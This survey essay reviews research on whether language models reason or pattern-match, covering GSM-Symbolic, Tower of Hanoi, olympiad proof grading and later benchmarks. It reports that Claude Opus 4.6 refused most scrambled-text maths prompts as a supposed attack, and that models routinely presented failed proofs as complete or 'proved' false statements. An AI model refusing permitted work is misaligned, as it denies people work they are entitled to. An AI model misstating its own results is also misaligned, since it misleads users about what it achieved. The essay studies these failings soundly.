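In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote part of the MATH benchmark as code that generates new versions of each problem, and planned a new release every quarter. They measured the "reasoning gap" between a model's score on the original problems and its score on unseen versions. A model that has learned the methods should have a gap of zero.

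Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions by replacing names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring divisions to come out whole. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 questions, or 50 tests of 100 questions each. They kept the numbers close in size to the originals to test reasoning more than arithmetic. The table shows results for some of their 25 models, including on the longer and distracting versions.

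| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
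| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did somewhat better on the original questions than on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as a reason. They tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original score is also uncertain because it rests on only 100 questions. The differences are not statistically significant under a test that accounts for this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from their critics' assumptions.

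A model with a 79% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right has a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, in its score. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the 50 new tests, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That spread is no larger than chance would produce in any solver that gets a fifth of such questions wrong, though Mirzadeh and colleagues present this kind of variation as a sign of fragile reasoning.

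The drop in scores from the original questions to the new versions is harder to dismiss. If the original questions are treated as a fifty-first draw from the templates, Phi-2's score on them is 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the new versions, Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 above, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly average. So some of the older models probably did find the originals easier, and memorisation would explain it. Slightly larger numbers might also explain part of the drop, because the new versions have more three-digit answers. They are unlikely to be the main cause, since two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

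### Extra steps and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened problems by adding clauses that affect the answer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that. The answer is \$31. An added clause lowers the rate to \$0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the price to \$24. A second added clause takes 25% off any bill over \$10, which reduces it further to \$18.

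For Gemma 2 9B, the first extra clause multiplied accuracy by 0.86 and the second by 0.61. If each clause only added one more chance of error, the two factors would be roughly equal. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this accelerating fall as support for the view that models match patterns. However, the second clause may just be harder, since in the phone example it adds both a condition and a percentage. o1-preview's accuracy hardly changed with either clause, so even in 2024 not all models had this weakness.

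Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses that look as if they matter, and every model they tested did worse. Shi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that irrelevant sentences distract models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, so that the model only had to follow the pattern of the examples. This barely helped some models, including Llama 3 8B, but some weaker ones improved a lot.

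When a model subtracts the small kiwis, it turns a description into a calculation because similar sentences usually call for one, which is a fair example of pattern matching. Other items are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The loaves cost \$9 each and the muffins \$3, so the intended answer is \$60. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered \$39. A person might do the same, reasonably assuming that the question mentions the donation for a reason. Children's scores on the same items would help, especially since Mirzadeh and colleagues appeal to what a child with real understanding would do.

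### The same questions in 2026

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) uses altered versions of the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated the versions, and 4,473 remained after automatic checks rejected about a fifth. The alterations range from rewording to instructions that contradict the task, mostly at five levels of severity. The scores below are accuracies, with more weight on versions whose text changed more.

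| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Reworded | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Padded with inessential detail | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

Irrelevant sentences made almost no difference to o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both already old models. This doesn't quite overturn the earlier result, because Golsefid's added sentences may have been less misleading than the clause about small kiwis. Golsefid also left the numbers unchanged, so a model that remembered the original answer would still be right. The drops in accuracy under conflicting instructions reflect which instructions a model follows more than whether it can do the arithmetic.

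Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. When essential information was missing, the four models identified the problem in 92% to 95% of cases. When the question rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4 mini identified it in 47% of cases and the others in only 7% or 8%. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number. The instruction to give a number may have encouraged this, but the questions with missing information had the same instruction. This looks like the kiwi error again, with models calculating from sentences without checking that they make sense. The finding should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o mini graded the responses, and Golsefid did not compare its grades with a person's.

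In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (April 2026) tested more recent models on AIME problems disguised in 13 ways, without changing any numbers. For instance, they reversed the order of the words, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text down one column of a grid and up the next. The prompt explained how to undo almost every disguise.

| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
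|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-7B have nearly the same figure for different reasons. Claude refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, perhaps because its safety filters flagged scrambled text as an attack, so its 52% is weak evidence of its mathematical ability. Nemotron-7B attempted the problems but failed to solve them. On one disguise, it wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,000, and got no answers right.

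Much of this tests whether a model can read the rearranged text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked down the columns, though the mathematics was the same. GPT-5.4's steady scores show that it can unscramble the text and then solve the problem, or perhaps recall the answer, since the problems are public and keep their original numbers.

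Another experiment by Golikov and colleagues shows how a score can fall when the method is not in doubt. They put several unrelated, undisguised problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. Its wording was identical in both cases, so the models' earlier work on the other problems must have interfered.

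### Tower of Hanoi

A puzzle can require far more steps than a word problem without any change to its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the solver moves the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the $n - 1$ on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$, which gives $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. The same method takes 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

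Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, used this puzzle and three others:

- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line must change places. With $n$ of each colour it takes $(n + 1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

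"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks.

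As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, its reasoning traces got shorter, even though it had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and could not reliably carry out exact steps.

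### How small errors multiply

An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error. Its chance of getting all $M$ moves right is $p^M$.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
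| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly can apply the method by any ordinary standard, yet it would fail the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 1,023 moves, almost two times out of three. Whole-run accuracy can therefore collapse even when the model makes only rare errors on individual moves.

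A constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results, however. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate a model would solve five disks only about half the time (0.98³¹ is 53%), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them almost perfectly. Its first error came after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant rate would put the first error at about the same move on average. So the models became less reliable per move on larger puzzles. They may have memorized the short solutions, or something about a long task may have disrupted a method they did have.

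River Crossing is better evidence of dependence on familiar material. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few solutions because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The comparison with the Tower of Hanoi is imperfect, since that puzzle has a simple rule for every move and River Crossing requires some search, though they answer that three pairs require very little.

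They also tested whether the collapse came from randomness in how models choose tokens. R1 collapsed at eight disks with the randomness turned off, but with it on, R1 still solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, and a single wrong move makes the whole solution fail.

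### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of its objections were right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and the first version of the Apple paper marked models as failing these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The collapse remains without these puzzles, because the models were already failing River Crossing at three pairs.

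Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disk solution, and the models failed well before that. Lawsen answers that models stop before they reach the limit, and quotes an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This surely happens, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves that the Apple team's program found in the first fifth of a solution.

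Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. The models could therefore state the method, so their failures were not caused by lacking it. But the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model could reproduce it from memory without understanding why it works. The short program may therefore be a worse test than the long list of moves for distinguishing understanding from pattern matching.

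### One move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the puzzle one move at a time, which should help if long answers are the problem. After each move, the models received the new position of the disks, and the software blocked illegal moves. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the whole solution at once. The models often looped, returning to a position and repeating what they had done there before. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the looping is hard to attribute to the effort of writing a long answer.

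Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, got much better results by putting the optimal strategy in the prompt and starting a fresh call for every step, showing the model only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. Majority voting can easily correct errors that are this rare and independent. If 11 calls vote on each move and each is right 92% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 moves, and a run of 1,023 moves succeeds about 92% of the time. With a single call per move, such a run would almost never succeed. Meyerson and colleagues used a similar voting scheme to complete a million-step task without an error.

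The two experiments differ in several ways. Su and colleagues gave models the full history of moves but no strategy, while Pushkin and Abbé gave them a strategy but no history. Pushkin and Abbé have some evidence that the history matters. In most of their tests, models that could complete many steps per call did worse than models limited to one step, even with the same strategy in the prompt. This would also help explain why the algorithm did not help in the Apple experiment, where models had to carry it out in one long response.

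In Checker Jumping, voting was not enough. GPT-5.2, set to a low reasoning effort, had the following success rates.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call, with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| With several steps of lookahead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the longer puzzle with 16, although a tester who stopped at 15 would have reported a collapse. The failures at 15 came from a few positions where the model was wrong more often than right, so taking more votes only confirmed the error. In the hardest of these, it added an extra checker when copying a long row of blue ones. Most of o4-mini's errors in this puzzle also came from writing down the new position incorrectly, whereas its errors in the Tower of Hanoi came mostly from choosing the wrong move. Most of the failures disappeared when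 Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict several steps ahead and pooled the overlapping predictions.

Miscounting a row of checkers is an execution error, and it is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the puzzle. The successes are also limited evidence that it does, because the prompt contains the strategy and the surrounding software tracks the position, so the model only has to apply a given rule once. A complete solution shows that the prompt, model and software together can execute the method reliably, but not that the model could have found the method or known to use it.

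### Models since GPT-5.5

All the models in the original experiment are now old. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quoted Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who called the Apple results "wrong" and blamed a quirk in how developers trained models at the time. "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue," Bubeck said, adding that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article gives no scores to support his statement.

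Newer models quite plausibly solve larger puzzles. Subbarao Kambhampati, a critic of claims about AI reasoning, agrees in the same article that they seem to. He thinks the Apple team found the number of steps that the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that developers have since raised that number without the models necessarily learning the algorithm. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published similar results, also says in the article that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning.

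A rerun could help settle whether models have the algorithm or developers have only raised the puzzle size at which they start to fail. It would need to record where the first error occurs as well as how many puzzles a model solves. In Tower of Hanoi, a model that has the algorithm should have about the same error rate per move with 12 disks as with 6. If developers have only raised the limit, the error rate should rise again at some larger size, and at a smaller size in puzzles that are rare on the web.

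### Training on altered problems

Scores that stay steady when problems are altered have become harder to interpret because the methods for altering them are now public. Developers can generate any number of word problems with new numbers or irrelevant clauses and train models on them. If this training lets models that rely on a shortcut pass almost as often as models that understand the problems, passing provides very little evidence of understanding.

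Such training can teach a model the method for a problem. After practising on thousands of versions of the kiwi problem, for example, a model may have learned to compute $3x + y$ for any $x$ and $y$. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning extends to harder problems by training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, using different templates from those in the test. The model got slightly better at problems with one extra clause and worse at problems with two. This is one small model from 2024, and developers now train on far more varied material, but the result shows that practice on one kind of alteration does not always carry over to another.

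A model may have learned in training how to handle a particular alteration. A tester can guard against this by pairing each altered problem with a nearly identical one that must be handled the opposite way. In one version of the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, and the answer is 190. In the other, five are rotten and Oliver throws them away, so the answer is 185. A model that has learned to always subtract the added number gets the first version wrong, and one that has learned to ignore added details gets the second wrong.

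## Proofs and research work marked by human experts

A model can remember or guess the numerical answer to a word problem, but a proof problem usually gives the statement to be proved, so all the marks are for the argument. Marking proofs is slow and expensive because it requires people who could solve the problems themselves, and until 2025 few researchers had done it for language models.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

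Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school competition with six problems worth seven points each. They ran the first models in March 2025, within hours of the problems' release, so that the solutions could not be in the training data. Each model attempted every problem four times.

All four markers had been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stage of selection. Each marked three problems, so two people independently marked every solution. They saw the finished proofs without the reasoning traces, and for the first six models they did not know which model had written each proof.

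The USAMO does not publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had checked. Problem 1 gives two positive integers $k$ and $d$ and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd $n$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$. With $k = 3$ and $n = 11$, the base is 22 and the digits are 2, 16 and 11. With $k = 3$ and $n = 101$, the base is 202 and the digits are 25, 50 and 101. The digits seem to grow with $n$, and the proof has to show that they always do.

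| Step in the proof of Problem 1 | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit, $a_i = \lfloor n^k/(2n)^i \rfloor \bmod 2n$ | 1 |
| Rearrange it to take the remainder before rounding down | 3 |
| Show that each digit is at least $\lfloor n/2^i \rfloor$ | 2 |
| Choose a large enough starting point for $n$, and show that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits | 1 |

Since $i$ is at most $k - 1$, any odd $n \geq 2^{k-1}(d+1)$ works. A model that only calculates examples and states the pattern gets at most the first point.

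| Model | Total (out of 42) | Problem 1 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The best model earned 30% of the marks, and seven of the 11 models earned less than 5%. Those seven made 168 attempts in total and earned full marks once, when Grok 3 solved Problem 1. At the time, leading models matched the best human contestants on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

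Petrov and colleagues added the four best models after the first round of marking, when solutions were already online, so contamination is harder to rule out for those models. The models can't have memorised the whole set, though, because they scored almost nothing on problems 2, 3, 5 and 6.

### What went wrong in the proofs

The markers recorded the first mistake in each failed proof. Faulty logic was the most common kind, and the models often labelled a crucial step trivial instead of proving it. The models' algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound. Human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem, but the models almost always presented the problem as solved, except in two attempts where o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

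An attempt at Problem 2 by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is typical. The problem gives a polynomial with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of a certain smaller degree $k$ has at least one zero coefficient, and the task is to prove that the polynomial has a non-real root. A natural way to start is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction by finding a divisor of degree $k$ with no zero coefficients. Flash Thinking's proof started this way, but then set the roots to 1, 2, 3 and so on. With those roots the divisors have no zero coefficients, and the proof ended there with a claimed contradiction.

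This proves the statement only for the chosen roots. The hard cases include the roots 1 and −1, which give $x^2 - 1$, where the coefficient of $x$ is zero. The text is laid out as a proof by contradiction but lacks the step that would make it cover every polynomial. Flash Thinking's attempts at Problem 2 averaged 0 points. Trying a convenient case is a good way to find the answer in a final-answer contest, and Petrov and colleagues suggest that the models carried this habit over to proofs.

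QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved similarly on Problem 5, which is to find all positive integers $k$ with a certain property. It correctly concluded that these are the even numbers, but then reasoned that the problem required a boxed answer and gave 2 as its final answer. The problem had no such requirement. Developers often train models to put a single result in a box so that a program can check it.

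### Short answers and full proofs compared

The two main parts of Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench test the same models on short-answer problems and full proofs (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). IMO-AnswerBench, the short-answer part, has 400 olympiad problems, which experts or models altered to make memorised solutions less useful. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems, half basic and half advanced, and human experts marked the proofs out of seven.

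| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The advanced proof problems are different from the short-answer problems and may be harder, so the fall in scores from the first column to the last doesn't by itself show that models guess their short answers. Comparing two models on the same problems avoids this difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 do equally well on short answers, but the advanced proofs separate them, with o3 earning about 43 of the 210 available points and DeepSeek-R1 about 8.

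The advanced set contains 18 newly written problems and the six from USAMO 2025. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that uses more computing power, scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems and 11.1% on the new ones. It got zero on three of the new problems because it failed to respond, but full marks on those would have raised its score to only about 28%. Deep Think's two scores were much closer, at 69.0% and 61.1%, so the new problems are probably not far harder. Luong and colleagues suspect that some models had overfitted to the public problems. However, Google used the benchmark while developing Deep Think, so that model's score is not an independent test.

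Expert marks can also differ widely for the same model and problems. On the six USAMO 2025 problems, o3 got 52% from Google's markers and 22% from Petrov and colleagues'. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got 0% and 30%, respectively. Google marked only one solution per problem, so chance explains part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four of its attempts for Petrov and colleagues. The markers may have differed in strictness, or the teams may have run the model differently.

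### From 5% to full marks

In July 2025, four months after the USAMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO, which also has six proof problems. That score would earn a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The IMO certified Google's result, but OpenAI did not enter the competition and instead evaluated its own model on the problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

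*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the next USAMO, held in March 2026. The results come from MathArena, a platform that some of the same researchers run to test models on mathematics. A jury of models marked the proofs first. The team then reviewed every solution by hand, although on the two geometry problems it mainly checked faults the jury had found.

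| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

The best models had gone from almost no marks to almost full marks in about a year. The gaps between models still depended on the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points lower on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues warn against ranking models on so few problems, since each is worth 17 percentage points. They have stopped using the competition as an active benchmark, partly because it has become too easy.

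*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO organisers for marking. RedNote said the rules forbade human help.

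Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*) entered a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, and official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026, *AutoFyn Technical Report*) ran five models unofficially, both in coding agents from the models' developers and in AutoFyn, software that has a model plan, write and check its work over many rounds. Models audited the resulting proofs, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

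| System | In its developer's agent | In AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

Hasan and colleagues were testing their own product and did not isolate the cause of the gains. Still, GLM 5.2's score rose 11 points with no change to the model. A low score on proofs may therefore reflect the surrounding software as much as the model's ability, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiments.

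### Learning to prove or training for the format

Scores may have risen because models learned to prove things, or because developers trained them to produce what olympiad markers reward. The models of early 2025 had learned largely from problems with checkable answers, and QwQ's boxed answer of 2 suggests that they were poorly prepared for proofs. Part of the improvement may come from preparing later models better.

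The Nemotron system shows how thorough the preparation has become. Moshkov and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, generate training material from nearly 16,000 hard proof problems. This produced about 127,000 examples of writing or revising proofs and 288,000 of judging them. They trained another version of Nemotron by reinforcement learning, rewarding good proofs of 9,597 problems that the model could already sometimes solve. At the IMO, the system began with 384 attempts at each problem, and copies of the model criticised and revised the most promising ones.

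This is training for the format, but it may also be a good way to learn to prove things. Human contestants also practise on past problems and study marked solutions. The IMO sets new problems each year, so neither people nor models can pass by reciting old proofs. The Nemotron system got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, which are traditionally the hardest. Model graders overrated its proofs of those two by only about two points in total, so they also marked them as far from complete. Earning full marks on four new problems takes more than imitating the style of a proof, but it doesn't show what the system would do when no proof exists.

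Asking models to prove false statements separates the two explanations better. A model that has mainly learned to write text in the form of a proof will "prove" a false statement as readily as a true one. In MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark, models try to prove plausible statements that recent research papers contradict. A model judge marks the responses, but it only has to decide what each response claims, which is much easier than checking a proof.

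Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13.8% on the March 2026 edition but earned 74.4% on the USAMO proofs that month. When the prompt also allowed it to disprove the statement, it accepted 81.3% of true statements and rejected 60.7% of false ones. By August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved a false statement in any of 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it could not find a proof.

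Google's Gemini 4 Argon is less reliable. It scored 39.8% on the October edition, where a model that always said it couldn't prove the statement would have scored 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon got 83.0% on that month's research questions with definite answers. It is hard to argue that GPT-6 Astra has learned only the form of a proof, but Gemini 4 Argon still often writes proofs of false statements. Training could also make models say out of habit that they can't prove a statement, so testers need to mix in true statements, as Dekoninck and colleagues did in March.

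Even a correct proof may show less insight than a reader expects. Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4 of USAMO 2025, a geometry problem, were correct. All nine relied on long algebraic calculations and used none of the geometric observations that make a short solution possible. If understanding means having a method that works in every case, algebra counts, even if people find it unenlightening. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that models' correct solutions differ widely in length, reliance on calculation and variety of methods, and that accuracy is a poor guide to most of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

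### Problems that nobody had solved

Olympiad problems are new, but they are meant to be solvable with techniques that well-prepared contestants know. Open problems are a stronger test of whether a model depends on recall, because a proof that nobody has found cannot be in the training data.

OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit distance problem is one example. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the maximum is five pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side, but mathematicians have worked on the general question ever since.

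Another example is the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's model Claude settled in December 2026. Any matrix acting on ordinary space maps some line or plane through the origin into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds for every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional analogue of ordinary space with complex coordinates. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator for which it does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, so the result does not depend on a marker's leniency.

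Claude could not have recalled this proof, but it could have recalled useful parts. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with no invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces, so the literature already contained techniques for building such counterexamples. A model might succeed by combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians also do. This takes more than noticing a resemblance, because the model has to choose techniques that fit together and adapt them without error. A misleading resemblance would have left a gap that the proof checker could find.

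Such a success is strong evidence of a model's ability on one problem but weaker evidence of its mathematical ability in general, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones they fail. A system with a 1% chance of solving any given open problem would have about an 87% chance of solving at least one of 200. Judging how widely a model's ability extends therefore requires knowing how many problems it attempted as well as how many it solved.

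MathArena's ArXivMath benchmark takes questions with definite answers from recent research papers. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions come from papers that resolved an open problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5% of the August questions correctly, and its scores on the September and October editions were only slightly lower.

But these are final answers, which a model can sometimes guess without a proof. A companion benchmark, ArXivLean, requires complete proofs of recent results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on the September edition, 47.2%, and scored 82.1% on that month's final-answer questions. The gap doesn't measure how often Opus guesses, because the questions differ and ArXivLean also requires writing in Lean. But it shows that a high score on research answers doesn't guarantee a proof.

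### Epoch AI's test of real work

Researchers often have to decide what is worth showing, which a proof problem already specifies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that no model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

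Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 had equal short-answer scores in 2025, but their proofs differed greatly in quality. In both cases, experts who read the full work found a difference that the other scores did not show.

The 17 points may not all reflect a difference in understanding, because work of this kind also depends on judgement and clear writing. These skills also mattered when Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and \$500 each to write a post for the MathArena blog. OpenAI's Sol and Astra wrote technically strong posts that a general reader could not follow. Only Claude Opus wrote one that was both relevant and new, although GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus on nearly all of MathArena's mathematical tests.

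Epoch also reports that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. One would expect a model that matches patterns to reuse familiar ideas, but an inexperienced researcher who understands the subject may do so too. A task on which the familiar idea leads to a wrong conclusion would help to distinguish pattern matching from inexperience.

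## Finding the faulty step in a solution

Step-level graders look for the point where a proof fails, which a mark out of seven doesn't show. They are most useful when the final answer is right, because then nobody has any other reason to suspect a mistake.

### One solution, several marks

Suppose a model answers the lamp problem (60 watts, ten minutes, 5% of the energy turned into light) in these five steps.

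| Step | Grounded | Valid | Coherent | Likely answer if a careful solver continues from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lamp runs for twenty minutes, which is 1,200 seconds | No | Yes | Yes | 68,400 J |
| 2. The energy used is half the power times the time | Yes | No | Yes | 34,200 J |
| 3. ½ × 60 × 1,200 = 36,000 J | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34,200 J |
| 4. 5% becomes light, so 95% becomes heat | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34,200 J |
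| 5. 95% of 36,000 J is 34,200 J | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34,200 J |

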